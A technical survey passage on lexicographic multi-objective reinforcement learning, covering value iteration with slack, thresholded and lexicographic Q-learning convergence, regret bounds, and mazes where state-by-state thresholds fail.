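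Li and Czarnecki replaced the fixed threshold in TLQ with a permitted loss from the best learned Q-value, and they describe the resulting method as essentially a Q-learning version of LVI. The designer sets the local slack directly. Their guarantee contains the same factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, even though the values are learned from experience.

With at most $h$ steps left and no discounting, the same argument limits the total loss to $h$ times the local slack. This bound applies to *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025), which extends LVI to objectives that depend on the worst single cost along a route. The planner adds the highest cost so far to the state because the best continuation depends on it. Its local slack is only a small tolerance. A tolerance of 0.001 over 200 steps would limit the total loss to 0.2.

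### One allowance for the whole journey

Miura and colleagues keep slack from accumulating by applying it only at the starting state $s_0$. When the objectives are costs, a policy is acceptable if $V_i^{\pi}(s_0) - V_i^*(s_0) \le \delta_i$, where $V_i^*(s_0)$ is the lowest expected cost that the earlier objectives allow. The planner may then use all the slack on one detour or spread it over many.

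Under this definition, the best policy may need to choose actions at random. In the paper's example, two paths lead from the start to the goal. The upper path costs 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and the lower path costs 1 and 0. With a slack of 0.3, the best policy takes the lower path 30% of the time, for average costs of 0.3 and 0.7. LVI does not randomise, so it always takes the upper path if the local slack is below 1 and always takes the lower path otherwise.

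Miura and colleagues found the same jumps when they compared the two methods on larger problems. In a search-and-rescue task, the first objective was to reach a survivor quickly and the second was to save fuel. As they increased the local slack, LVI switched suddenly between fast and economical policies, while the optimal policies traded time for fuel more gradually. On two of three simulated racetracks, both methods reached similar values on each objective, but LVI's fluctuated more. On the third, LVI gave up no time to improve the other objectives, but the two methods' results on those objectives did not differ significantly.

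With strict lexicographic orders, some policy is optimal from every starting point. Shakerinava and colleagues regard this as an advantage over constrained problems, which do not guarantee such a policy. Measuring slack from the starting state loses this advantage too. Whether the robot should take a detour at a junction can depend on where its journey began, because another start may require it to use its allowance elsewhere.

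### When regions disagree

With several regions, LVI updates the states in one region while holding the values in the others fixed, then moves to the next. It repeats this cycle until nothing changes. But a new policy in one region changes the values used in neighbouring regions, which may change their policies too.

The convergence proof therefore needs an assumption that Wray and colleagues call "proper partitions". The region with the largest remaining error must converge first and then stay fixed while the others converge. This is plausible if dependence between regions runs in only one direction. In the driving example, an alert driver can become tired but a tired driver can't become alert again, so the planner can compute the values for a tired driver first and then use them for an alert one. No such order exists for a warehouse robot that keeps crossing between two zones, because the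 values in each zone depend on those in the other.

Wray and colleagues also describe LVI's solution as a Nash equilibrium, in which each region is a player and no player can gain by changing only its own actions. They clip each player's payoff at the best value minus the slack, and the slack bound ensures that every player already receives this maximum. The equilibrium therefore does not show that the regions work well together.

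Rankings for different regions may work together badly. Suppose a robot puts speed first in most of a warehouse but avoiding slips first on a wet floor. The first ranking may send it across the wet floor and the second may turn it back, so it goes back and forth without delivering anything. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, criticise the 2015 model because it cannot resolve such conflicts, offers no principled method for drawing the regions, and does not let rewards differ between them.

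The method uses LVI. It first solves the problem once for each ranking, as if that ranking applied everywhere, then builds a policy by taking each state's action from the plan for its region. Next, it looks for states from which the robot can never reach the goal. If it finds any, it recalculates the plans for the less important regions while keeping those for the more important ones fixed. It recalculates more important regions only if the robot still can't reach the goal from some states. The model has no slack, so every ranking is strict.

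Rustagi and colleagues tested the method on five versions of each of three simulated tasks. An underwater robot had to deposit a chemical sample without harming coral, a warehouse robot had to deliver packages, and a taxi had to drop off passengers. The table gives the percentage of trials that reached the goal.

| Method | Underwater robot | Warehouse robot | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 model, adapted to these tasks | 39.2 | 28.3 | 88.7 |
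| Assembled plans without repair | 88.4 | 83.0 | 95.2 |
| Assembled plans with repair | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| With repair, regions inferred from an expert | 97.2 | 96.4 | 62.8 |

The first row comes from the researchers' own adaptation of the 2015 model, which solves the regions in order of importance. The last row shows how much the results depend on drawing the regions correctly. The planner inferred them from ten example journeys by a simulated expert, and its mistakes hurt its performance in the taxi task.

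### The driving experiments

Wray and colleagues tested LVI on road data for parts of ten US cities. Each state recorded the car's previous and current intersections, whether the driver was tired, and whether the car was driving itself. At each intersection, the planner chose a road. If the speed limit was at least 30 miles per hour, it also chose whether the car should drive itself. An alert driver became tired with a probability of 0.1.

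The time cost of each road was the number of seconds spent on it, plus 5 seconds for delays such as traffic lights. The fatigue cost was proportional to the time a tired driver spent driving manually, and negligible otherwise. Time ranked first when the driver was alert, and fatigue ranked first when the driver was tired. The slack on the expected journey time was 10 seconds. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the guaranteed bound would reduce this to 0.1 seconds per intersection.

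On a map of central Boston, the resulting policy sent an alert driver along a more direct route and a tired one along a longer route where the car could drive itself. This is the intended behaviour, but it mainly results from the change in ranking. The paper does not compare journeys with and without slack, so the effect of the 10 seconds of slack is unclear.

The numerical results concern computing time. LVI took 1.1 to 4.4 times as long as value iteration on a weighted sum. For New York, the largest problem, with 3,608 states, LVI took about 16,200 seconds, compared with about 14,500 for the weighted sum. A version for graphics processors cut LVI's time for New York to 526 seconds, about a thirtieth, but was slightly slower than the ordinary version for Chicago, the smallest problem.

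Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) later applied lexicographic preferences with slack to agents that cause unintended side effects because their models of the world are incomplete.

### When the planner cannot observe the state

A real car can only estimate whether its driver is tired. *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray and Zilberstein, 2015) extended the model to partially observable problems, where the planner uses a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. In the paper's experiments, a sensor identified the driver's condition correctly 75% of the time. If the initial belief that the driver is tired is 50%, one reading of "tired" raises it to 75% and a second raises it to 90%, assuming the driver's condition does not change between readings.

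LVI then filters actions for each belief instead of each state. The bound on accumulated losses stays the same. Wray and Zilberstein use one ranking for all beliefs, so their convergence proof does not need the assumption about regions. They consider slack essential here because two plans are very unlikely to tie exactly at any belief. Without slack, the planner would usually optimise the first objective and ignore the rest.

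There are infinitely many beliefs, however, and exact planning is too slow for large problems. Wray and Zilberstein's faster method updates values only at a sample of beliefs. This introduces an error, which they subtract from the local slack:

$$\eta_i = \max\left\{0,\; (1-\gamma)\,\delta_i - \frac{R_i^{\max} - R_i^{\min}}{1-\gamma}\, d\right\}$$

Here $R_i^{\max}$ and $R_i^{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards on the objective, and $d$ is the greatest distance from any belief to the nearest sampled belief. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a total slack of 1 and a reward range of 1, the formula gives $0.01 - 100d$, so some slack remains only if $d$ is below 0.0001.

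The driving experiments used about five sampled beliefs for each combination of car position and driving mode, far too few to meet that condition. Because $d$ is hard to compute, Wray and Zilberstein estimate it from the sampled beliefs alone. The estimate is too low, so they allow more slack than their proof supports. The conflict between the guarantee and the practical benefit of slack is therefore even greater than in fully observed problems.

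## When lexicographic Q-learning provably converges

LVI requires the transition probabilities and rewards. An agent without them has to filter actions by estimates that are still changing. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues published a value-based algorithm for this case and proved that it converges to a lexicographically optimal policy. The proof covers only strict priority, with a small tolerance for estimation error.

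### The algorithm

In this section, $\tau$ without a subscript is the tolerance. The agent keeps one table of Q-values per objective and filters actions as LVI does, but it uses learned estimates and keeps the actions whose estimates are within $\tau$ of the best remaining action's.

Skalse and colleagues call their rule for choosing actions lexicographic $\epsilon$-greedy. With probability $\epsilon$, the agent takes a random action. Otherwise it filters the actions by all $K$ objectives and picks at random from $A_K(s)$. $\epsilon$ must fall to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over time is infinite, for example as $1/n$ on the $n$-th visit to a state.

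*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes almost the same filter, but allows a different tolerance for each objective and sets the last one to zero. This does no harm, because near-tied actions are kept only so that later objectives can be used to choose among them.

After each step, the agent updates every table with a maximum over the actions that the more important objectives allow:

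$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\left(r_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in A_{i-1}(s')} Q_i(s',a')\right)$$

Unlike the TLQ update, this one has no clipping. Each objective can also have its own discount factor.

Suppose new padding makes the back corridor exactly as safe as the ring road. The delivery robot's routes from the depot then have (safety, time) values of (0.99, −20) by the ring road, (0.99, −16) by the corridor and (0.90, −6) by the main hall. Its learned safety estimates for the first two are 0.9903 and 0.9898. With a tolerance of 0.01, the ring road and the corridor both pass the safety filter, and the best remaining time value is −16. If the robot has just driven 4 minutes to the depot, its undiscounted time target for that drive is −4 − 16 = −20. With no tolerance, only the ring road would pass, and the target would be −24.

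SARSA replaces the maximum with the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next. If the robot explores the main hall, its target for that step is −4 − 6 = −10. Expected SARSA instead averages the Q-values of the actions the agent might take next. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the average time from the depot is 0.9 × (−16) + 0.1 × (−14) = −15.8, so the target is −19.8. Both targets include the effects of exploration, which disappear only as $\epsilon$ falls to zero.

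Double Q-learning addresses a different problem, which is that the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high because it favours actions the agent has overestimated. The agent therefore keeps two tables for each objective. At each step it picks one at random to update, uses that table to choose the best allowed next action, and takes that action's value from the other table. It filters actions by the average of the two tables.

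### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 states that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy, with any of the first three update rules, if five conditions hold:

1. The sets of states and actions are finite.
2. The rewards are bounded.
3. Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy is certain to reach the end of the episode.
4. For every action in every state, the learning rates lie between 0 and 1, their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite.
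5. The tolerance is positive and smaller than the smallest difference between the true Q-values of two actions.

The first four conditions are standard for Q-learning. A learning rate of $1/n$ on the $n$-th update satisfies condition 4, but a fixed rate does not, because its squares add up to infinity. Condition 4 also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often.

The proof is by induction on the objectives. Suppose the tables for the first $n$ objectives converge to their true values. Eventually, all their estimates are accurate enough for the filter to distinguish real ties from real differences. From then on, the set of actions available for objective $n+1$ never changes, and learning that objective is ordinary Q-learning with fewer actions, so its table converges too.

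At the depot, the smallest real difference in safety is 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09. If every estimate is within $e$ of the truth, the estimates for tied routes can differ by up to $2e$, and the estimate for the main hall is at least $0.09 - 2e$ below the best. With a tolerance of 0.01, the filter is guaranteed to be correct once $e$ is below 0.005. A tolerance of 0.045, half the gap, would allow errors of up to 0.0225.

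The lower tables start learning before the sets settle, so their early targets may be wrong. Skalse and colleagues show that the expected error in a new target for objective $n+1$ is at most

$$\gamma_{n+1}\, e_t + c_t$$

where $e_t$ is the largest current error in that table and $c_t$ is the disturbance from exploration and unsettled sets. Since $c_t$ goes to zero and $\gamma_{n+1}$ is below 1, new targets are eventually more accurate than the table they correct. The infinite sum of learning rates gives the agent enough further updates to outweigh anything it learned earlier.

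Without discounting, $\gamma_{n+1}$ equals 1 and no longer shrinks the error. Skalse and colleagues then give the error in each state a weight that grows with the state's distance from the end of the episode. Because every policy must eventually end the episode, there is always some chance of moving closer to the end, where the weights are smaller, so the weighted error is again multiplied by a factor below 1.

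Theorem 2 gives the same result for Double Q-learning under the same conditions, with a shorter proof. Once the sets of allowed actions stop changing, the agent behaves like an ordinary Double Q-learner in an environment that contains only those actions. It starts from the values in its tables at that moment, and ordinary Double Q-learning converges from any starting values.

Skalse and colleagues claim the convergence proof as an advance on the 1998 paper, whose own argument has no tolerance to secure the ties.

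### How small the tolerance must be

Skalse and colleagues write condition 5 as

$$0 < \tau < \min_{i,\,s,\,a \neq a'} \left|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a')\right|$$

where $q_i$ is the true Q-value. Taken literally, this rules out ties. If two actions tie on any objective in any state, the minimum is zero and no positive tolerance is small enough. But if no actions tie, the first objective always leaves a single action and the others never decide anything. The theorem would then apply only to problems that do not need a lexicographic method.

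The minimum must therefore be the smallest non-zero difference. The proof still works with this reading, as the depot example shows. The paper's supplement explicitly discusses tied actions.

Even then, a designer cannot check the condition in advance, because it depends on the values the agent is trying to learn. Skalse and colleagues call it "quite strong" for this reason. The smallest non-zero difference in value between two actions can also be tiny in a large problem. With 512 states, four actions and 16 objectives, there are 49,152 such differences to consider, and a single tolerance has to be smaller than all those that are not zero.

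A single tolerance is also awkward when the objectives have different units. At the depot, a tolerance of 0.01 suits probabilities but is far stricter than necessary for objectives measured in minutes. The supplement therefore lets the tolerance depend on the state, the objective, the time and the current estimates. Each tolerance then only has to be smaller than the gaps for that objective in that state.

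One option is to set the tolerance to a fixed proportion of the size of the best Q-value, which helps when the designer does not know the scale of the rewards. But this fails when the best value is zero. If a collision gives a reward of −1 and two routes are both safe, the tolerance shrinks toward zero as the robot learns, and small errors in the Q-values again make one route look safer than the other.

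Another option is to store Q-values at low precision, so that small differences disappear in rounding. This is only an approximate substitute, since two nearly equal estimates can still round in opposite directions. For example, to two decimal places, 0.9849 rounds to 0.98 and 0.9851 rounds to 0.99.

### Shrinking the tolerance over time

One way to avoid guessing the gap is to let the tolerance shrink towards zero, so that it eventually falls below any gap. Skalse and colleagues warn that this can fail if the tolerance shrinks faster than the estimates converge.

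Suppose two routes are equally safe, but the robot's safety estimate for one rises more slowly, so that the estimates differ by $1/n$ after $n$ updates. A tolerance of $1/n^2$ is smaller than this difference at every step after the first. After 100 updates, the difference is 0.01 and the tolerance is 0.0001. The robot rejects the route with the lower estimate every time, although the estimates converge to the same value. If that route is quicker, the robot never uses it and learns the table for time from the wrong set of actions.

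A tolerance of $1/\sqrt{n}$ would keep both routes, since it is 0.1 after 100 updates. But it would take longer to remove routes that are really worse. With perfect estimates, a route less safe by 0.01 would pass the filter until $n$ exceeded 10,000.

Skalse and colleagues expect that a very slowly decreasing tolerance will work reliably in practice. Theorem 1 does not cover this case, because it requires the tolerance to have a positive limit. They conjecture that linking the tolerance to how fast the Q-values change would give a guarantee that holds with high probability, but they did not pursue the idea because it would need extra computation and theory.

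### When the tolerance is too large

Proposition 1 gives a weaker guarantee that holds for any positive tolerance, as long as the first four conditions are met. If $\pi^*$ is a lexicographically optimal policy and $\pi_t$ is the agent's policy at time $t$, then in the limit

$$J_1(\pi^*) - J_1(\pi_t) \le \frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}, \qquad J_2(\pi^*) - J_2(\pi_t) \le \frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

where $J_i$ is the expected return on objective $i$. This is the same worst case as for accumulated slack in LVI, and Skalse and colleagues show with a one-state example that the loss can be that large. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of 0.001 allows a loss of 0.1, which is considerable if the first objective is the probability of safe delivery. For episodes without discounting, the bound is infinite.

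The bound holds for the first objective because in Q-learning the tolerance does not affect the first table, so that table's values converge to the true values, and each action the agent takes loses at most $\tau$. On the second objective, a larger tolerance allows more actions, so the best value in the second table cannot fall. The agent loses at most $\tau$ per step relative to a value at least as high as the one $\pi^*$ achieves.

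Nothing similar follows for a third objective. Suppose the robot ranks intact delivery first, time second and battery use third, and has two routes:

| Route | Probability of intact delivery | Minus minutes | Minus battery use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal path | 0.990 | −20 | −5 |
| Market street | 0.985 | −19 | −80 |

The lexicographically optimal choice is the canal path. With a tolerance of 0.01, however, both routes pass the first filter, and Market Street wins on the second because it is a minute faster. The robot loses only 0.005 on the first objective, but it uses 75 percentage points more of its battery. The numbers in the last column do not affect the choice, so the loss there could be any size.

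The agent's policy may also keep changing if an action's true value is exactly $\tau$ below the best on one objective and the action is better on the next. For example, if the tolerance $\tau$ is 0.01 and two routes are worth 0.99 and 0.98, small errors in the value estimates keep moving the second route in and out of the allowed set. Skalse and colleagues think this is unlikely, but Proposition 1 does not rule it out.

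### What the theorem leaves out

Theorem 1 does not cover deliberate slack. If a designer is willing to give up 0.04 of safety to save time, the tolerance must be larger than some real gaps, which violates condition 5. Then only Proposition 1 applies. Tercan and Prabhu note that Skalse and colleagues restrict their method to strict lexicographic order by requiring very small slack.

It does not cover thresholds either. A similar induction would probably show that the tables converge in the version of TLQ that stores unclipped values, provided no true value lies exactly on a threshold. The first table would converge as usual, the set of actions above the threshold would stop changing, and the next table would then converge. But convergence would not make the resulting policy optimal, because the first table would still measure the best attainable result rather than what the agent will obtain.

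Even with a strict order, the convergence result covers a narrower class of preferences than the theory of Shakerinava and colleagues. Skalse and colleagues update each table using only its own rewards and values. In the safety-first preferences that Shakerinava and colleagues derive, rewards count only if no catastrophe follows. A reward of 10 therefore adds only 9 if the probability of staying safe afterwards is 0.9, so updating the second table requires information from the first. Shakerinava and colleagues prove a theorem on optimal policies that allows one objective to depend on another in this way, but it requires every objective to be discounted. The probability of safety is not discounted, so the theorem as proved does not cover the safety-first case. They also do not propose a learning algorithm.

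The guarantee also covers only the policy the agent eventually learns. To satisfy condition 4, a robot must keep trying every action, including dangerous ones. Skalse and colleagues state that their algorithms do not guarantee safety during learning.

### Learning time

Theorem 1 does not address how long learning takes. Skalse and colleagues measured this on randomly generated problems with 256 or 512 states, four actions, and up to 16 rewards. For each trial, they generated 30 problems and counted the episodes until the agent's average reward per episode became stable. They tested Q-learning, Expected SARSA, Double Q-learning and two policy-gradient versions, which adjust the policy directly. They report that learning time grew less than proportionally with the number of rewards and conclude that the algorithms can handle many objectives.

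The value-based agents in this experiment did not meet the theorem's conditions. They used a fixed learning rate of 0.01 and explored 5% of the time throughout. Their tolerance was 1% of the best Q-value, which was very probably larger than some of the gaps. The experiment also measured when rewards stabilized, which is not the same as reaching a lexicographically optimal policy.

Random problems may also be unusually easy in this respect. Exact ties are unlikely when rewards are random, so under a strict order the first objective would determine almost every action. The other objectives could affect the policy only where the 1% tolerance created a tie. In a task where many actions are equally safe, the later objectives affect more choices, and learning time might grow differently.

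### Bounds on the cost of learning

Since 2025, several papers have proved efficiency bounds for learning with ranked objectives, but none analyses the 2022 algorithm. Policy-gradient methods now have guarantees too, as in *LPPG-RL*.

The simplest case has one state, in which the learner chooses repeatedly among fixed options. *Beyond the Lower Bound* analyses LexElim-Out, which tests the options and removes any that appears worse on the current objective by more than twice a confidence width. This width narrows as the learner collects data. The number of trials needed to rule out an option grows with $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is its gap from the best, so halving the gap quadruples the trials needed.

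LexElim-Out takes as input the number of options that tie for the best on each objective, and moves to the next objective when that many remain. This number replaces the smallest gap as an input, but it is also unknown. Any learner that has to identify exact ties needs some outside information of this kind, because no finite amount of data can distinguish a tie from a sufficiently small difference.

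A second algorithm in the same paper, LexElim-In, uses the rewards on all objectives at once. Its guarantee depends on $\lambda$, a bound on how much any option can gain over the best option on a lower objective for each unit it loses on a higher one. If $\lambda$ is small, the best option cannot be much worse on the second objective than an option close to it on the first, so an option that is much worse cannot be the best. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and an option is worse by 0.01 on the first objective and by 0.5 on the second. The effective gap is 0.25 instead of 0.01, and $1/\Delta^2$ falls from 10,000 to 16. This is how LexElim-In can beat the known lower bound for a learner with a single objective.

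*Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) extends the single-state results to rewards that depend on an unknown low-rank matrix. Its learner first explores for a period whose length grows with the square root of the total number of rounds.

For sequential problems, Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, claim the first algorithm with a proven regret bound. Regret is the total return the agent loses during learning compared with a lexicographically optimal policy, and they bound it separately for each objective. They assume that transitions and rewards are linear functions of a set of features, which holds for any finite problem if each state-action pair has its own feature.

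Their algorithm links the tolerance to the uncertainty in the estimates, much as Skalse and colleagues had suggested. In a finite problem, the uncertainty about an action that the agent has tried $n$ times is $1/\sqrt{1+n}$. The agent chooses an action in stages:

1. If the uncertainty about any action is above 1/2, meaning fewer than three trials, the agent takes that action.
2. Otherwise it filters the actions by each objective in turn, with a tolerance that matches an uncertainty of 1/2.
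3. It repeats the process with the remaining actions at an uncertainty of 1/4, then 1/8, and so on.
4. Once the uncertainty about every remaining action is at most $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the total number of episodes, it filters once more and chooses at random from what is left.

The tolerance shrinks only as fast as the data justify. After each episode, the agent refits its Q-values to all the data it has collected.

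The tolerance for objective $i$ is proportional to $2 + 4\lambda + \dots + 4\lambda^{i-1}$, so lower-ranked objectives get wider tolerances if $\lambda$ is above zero. The wider tolerances prevent the error in the three-objective example. Market street loses 0.005 of safety and gains a minute, so $\lambda$ must be at least 200. With $\lambda = 200$ and a safety tolerance of 0.01, the time tolerance is 401 times as large, or about 4 minutes, and the canal path passes the second filter. As the robot collects more data, the safety tolerance falls below 0.005 and the first filter removes market street.

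Xue and colleagues say that the Bellman optimality equation does not hold in this setting. This is true of a lower-ranked objective if the maximum is taken over all actions. It does not conflict with Theorem 1, because the updates there take the maximum only over the allowed actions.

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the regret on objective $i$ after $N$ episodes of $H$ steps with $d$ features is at most

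$$\left(1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{i-1}\right) d H^2 \sqrt{N}$$

The bound on the average loss per episode therefore falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. It does not depend on a smallest gap, but the designer has to supply $\lambda$ instead, and the guarantee weakens quickly as $\lambda$ grows. With $\lambda = 200$, the factor in brackets is 1 for the first objective, 201 for the second and 40,201 for the third. If the linear model is only approximate, Xue and colleagues add a term that grows in proportion to $N$, so the bound on the average loss no longer falls to zero.

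The guarantee is also weak for small tables. With 100 states and four actions, $d$ is 400. For episodes of 20 steps, the bound on the first objective is then $160{,}000\sqrt{N}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Rewards in the model lie between 0 and 1, so no agent can lose more than 20 per episode, or $20N$ in total. The bound improves on this limit only after 64 million episodes.

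## Why state-by-state thresholds fail over whole episodes

The guarantees in the previous section cover strict priority. With thresholds or deliberate slack, an agent can choose badly even when its Q-values are exact and the environment is deterministic. This happens because the designer's preference applies to the return of the whole episode, but the filter compares only the future rewards available from the current state.

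### Rewards already received

Let $P_t$ be the discounted reward on the first objective that the agent has collected by step $t$. If it takes action $a$ and then does as well as possible on that objective, the whole episode returns $P_t + \gamma^t Q_1(s,a)$. This reaches the threshold $\tau_1$ only if

$$Q_1(s,a) \ge \frac{\tau_1 - P_t}{\gamma^t}$$

TLQ compares $Q_1(s,a)$ with $\tau_1$ itself. The two tests agree at the start of the episode, when $P_t$ and $t$ are both zero, but can differ at any later step.

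This is the conflict described earlier between clipping and the Bellman equation. The best continuation depends on $P_t$, which neither the state nor the Q-values include.

Tercan describes a driver whose employer reimburses highway tolls up to a fixed budget. The driver's first objective is to stay within the budget, and the second is to enjoy the trip. Suppose the budget is $10, which makes the threshold −10, and the trip has two legs with a choice of road on each:

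| Leg | Road | Toll | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Coast road | $6 | 4 |
| First | Inland road | $3 | 1 |
| Second | Road to the lake | $8 | 10 |
| Second | Road to the old town | $3 | 5 |

The best trip within the $10 budget takes the coast road and then the road to the old town, for $9 and a pleasure of 9. TLQ with unclipped values exceeds the budget. At the start, the cheapest second leg costs $3, so the coast road has a first Q-value of −9 and the inland road −6. Both meet the threshold of −10, and the agent takes the coast road because it is more enjoyable. At the junction, the agent has only $4 left, but the threshold is still −10. The roads to the lake and the old town have values of −8 and −3, so both meet it, and the agent drives to the lake, paying $14 in total.

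Storing clipped values does not help. Both roads from the junction are then worth −10, so at the start the coast road is worth −16 and the inland road −13. Neither reaches the threshold, so the agent takes the inland road, which has the higher value. It then drives to the lake and pays $11.

If the first objective brings gains instead of costs, the agent errs in the opposite direction. With a threshold of 8, an agent that has already collected 5 needs only 3 more, but the filter still tests its future gains against 8. The agent therefore keeps sacrificing the second objective for gains beyond the threshold, which have no value.

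The 2011 grid-world experiments showed that TLQ fails when the thresholded objective gives rewards before the episode ends. Tercan and Prabhu knew of no other failure reported before their own work.

### A taxonomy of objectives

To find out where else TLQ fails, Tercan and Prabhu classify objectives in three ways. The first is whether an objective has a threshold; in a thresholded lexicographic problem, all but the last do. The second is whether it is an endpoint objective, with rewards only in terminal states, or a path objective, with a reward in at least one non-terminal state. The third is whether it is "terminating", meaning that unfinished episodes return less than finished ones, which gives the agent an incentive to end the episode.

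A penalty for each minute is a terminating objective, but avoiding damage is not, because a robot can avoid damage forever by standing still. Whether an endpoint objective is terminating depends on the sign of its reward. A positive reward for reaching the goal encourages the agent to end the episode, while a penalty for a crash that ends the episode encourages it to avoid that ending.

| Thresholded objective | Last objective | Result for TLQ |
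|---|---|---|
| Endpoint, terminating (find a valuable treasure) | Terminating (save time) | Worked in the 2011 experiments |
| Endpoint, non-terminating (avoid a crash) | Various driving goals | Worked for Li and Czarnecki |
| Path | Terminating or not | Failed in the 2011 experiments |
| Endpoint, terminating (reach a goal) | Non-terminating (avoid bad tiles) | Failed for Tercan and Prabhu |

The two successes are case studies, so they don't prove that TLQ will succeed on other problems of the same type. Tercan expects it to miss the best policy in many of those problems.

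The failure in the last row applies to a common kind of control task, in which a robot must reach a goal and should also take a good route. The agent receives no reward before the end, so it has no past rewards to forget.

### A goal the robot has no reason to enter

Tercan and Prabhu demonstrate this failure on a maze of nine cells:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | free | goal | free |
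| **Centre** | bad tile | bad tile | free |
| **Bottom** | free | start | free |

The robot moves up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. It receives a reward $R$ on the first objective when it reaches the goal, and loses 5 on the second objective for each bad tile it steps on. The direct route takes two moves and crosses one bad tile, while a detour up the right-hand side takes four moves and crosses none. Suppose the designer wants the detour.

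With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the first Q-value of a move is $0.95^d$, where $d$ is the smallest number of further moves needed to reach the goal. At the start, this value is 0.95 for moving up, 0.9025 for moving into the bottom wall, and 0.857 for moving right. In the top right cell, it is 1 for moving left into the goal and 0.95 for moving into a wall.

If the agent stores clipped values, only the final move into the goal can be worth the full threshold. The value of any earlier move is multiplied by 0.95 for each further move needed to reach the goal. The filter therefore keeps only moves on a shortest path, and the robot crosses the bad tile whatever the threshold is.

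With unclipped values, the result depends on the threshold or slack, but no setting makes the robot take the detour and finish:

| Threshold | Slack | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9025 | Below 0.0475 | Crosses the bad tile and reaches the goal |
| Between 0.857 and 0.9025 | Between 0.0475 and 0.093 | Stays at the start, moving into the wall |
| 0.857 or lower | 0.093 or higher | Avoids bad tiles but has no reason to enter the goal |

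In the middle row, the filter rejects the detour but accepts a wasted move, which the robot repeats forever because it carries no penalty on the second objective. In the bottom row, entering the goal and wandering around it are equally good on the second objective. A robot that breaks ties at random will eventually reach the goal, but one that always breaks them the same way may never get there. Tercan describes this as a region around the goal, whose size depends on the threshold and the discount factor, where every move is acceptable and nothing makes the robot go further in.

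For slack, Tercan and Prabhu derive the conflict algebraically. In the top right cell, the filter must reject a wasted move worth $\gamma R$ in favour of the goal, worth $R$, so the slack $\delta$ has to satisfy

$$\delta < R(1-\gamma)$$

At the start, the filter must accept a move to the right, worth $\gamma^3 R$, although moving up is worth $\gamma R$. This requires

$$\delta \ge R\gamma(1-\gamma^2)$$

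At $\gamma = 0.95$, the slack would have to be both below 0.05 and at least 0.093. Dividing both limits by $R(1-\gamma)$ shows that the limits are compatible only if $\gamma(1+\gamma) < 1$, or $\gamma$ below about 0.62.

Such a low discount factor has little practical use, because at 0.6 a reward ten steps away is discounted to 0.6% of its value. The two conditions are also necessary for the wanted route but do not guarantee it. With $\gamma = 0.6$ and a slack of 0.39, both conditions hold, but a wasted move at the start is worth 0.36 and the detour only 0.216. Any slack large enough to allow the detour also allows the wasted move, and the second objective does not distinguish between them.

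Removing the discount makes the problem worse, because the robot can then reach the goal from anywhere at full value and every move ties on the first objective. A penalty of 1 for every move that does not reach the goal also fails. Without discounting, the slack would have to be less than 1 to reject a wasted move beside the goal, but at least 2 to accept the detour.

The problem does not show up in Deep Sea Treasure because the second objective there is to save time. Once every remaining move is acceptable on the first objective, the second one leads the submarine to a treasure. Tercan and Prabhu think this is why the 2011 experiments did not reveal the failure.

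### Detours in the wrong places

State-by-state thresholds can still fail when a second objective pushes the robot to finish. Tercan and Prabhu give a longer maze with three columns and eleven rows. The start is in the middle of row 0, and the goal is in the middle of row 10. Four of the rows contain bad tiles. In rows 1 and 9, the bad tiles carry a penalty of 5 each and leave only the right-hand column free. In rows 3 and 7, they carry a penalty of 4 each and leave only the left-hand column free.

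From the middle column, avoiding any one of these rows takes two extra moves. A designer who considers two moves a fair price for avoiding a loss of 5, but not a loss of 4, wants detours around rows 1 and 9 only. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the filter sees the following values just before each row:

| Row ahead | Penalty | Value of starting the detour | Loss compared with going straight on |
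|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.569 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.630 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.774 | 0.084 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.857 | 0.093 |

A threshold accepts every detour whose value is high enough. Later detours have higher values, so a threshold that accepts an early detour also accepts the later ones. For example, accepting the detour at row 1 requires a threshold of 0.569 or lower, which also accepts the other three. Slack accepts every detour whose loss is small enough. Later detours also have larger losses, so the slack needed to accept the one at row 9, at least 0.093, also accepts the three earlier ones.

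Both problems come from discounting. The discounted value of the goal reward rises as the robot approaches the goal, so the same two-move delay reduces that value by a larger amount. Tercan and Prabhu also consider setting the slack as a proportion of the best value, which removes this effect. Every detour then lowers the value by 9.75%, so the filter accepts all four detours or none, and the robot may repeat an accepted delay any number of times.

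They treat the four decisions separately because a policy must choose an action in every cell. A robot that begins at the start needs only one detour to avoid both of the costlier rows, because it can stay in the right-hand column all the way up. A slack of 0.065 allows that route, provided the second objective also penalizes time enough to keep the robot moving. But the designer would have to know the maze's layout to choose this slack, and with the same slack, a robot placed just below row 9 in the middle column would cross the bad tile.

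### Fruit Tree Navigation

Tercan and Prabhu also tested TLQ on Fruit Tree Navigation, an existing benchmark with six objectives. The agent walks down a binary tree, turning left or right at five forks. Each of the 32 leaves holds a fruit with random amounts of six nutrients, and the agent must find the fruit that best matches the user's ranking and thresholds.

Under the taxonomy, this task resembles the ones TLQ can solve, because all the rewards come at the end. Yet TLQ failed to find the desired leaf in results averaged over three random seeds. The researchers' own gradient-projection method, which adjusts the policy directly, found it with a suitable setting. The researchers conclude that TLQ may fail as the number of objectives grows.

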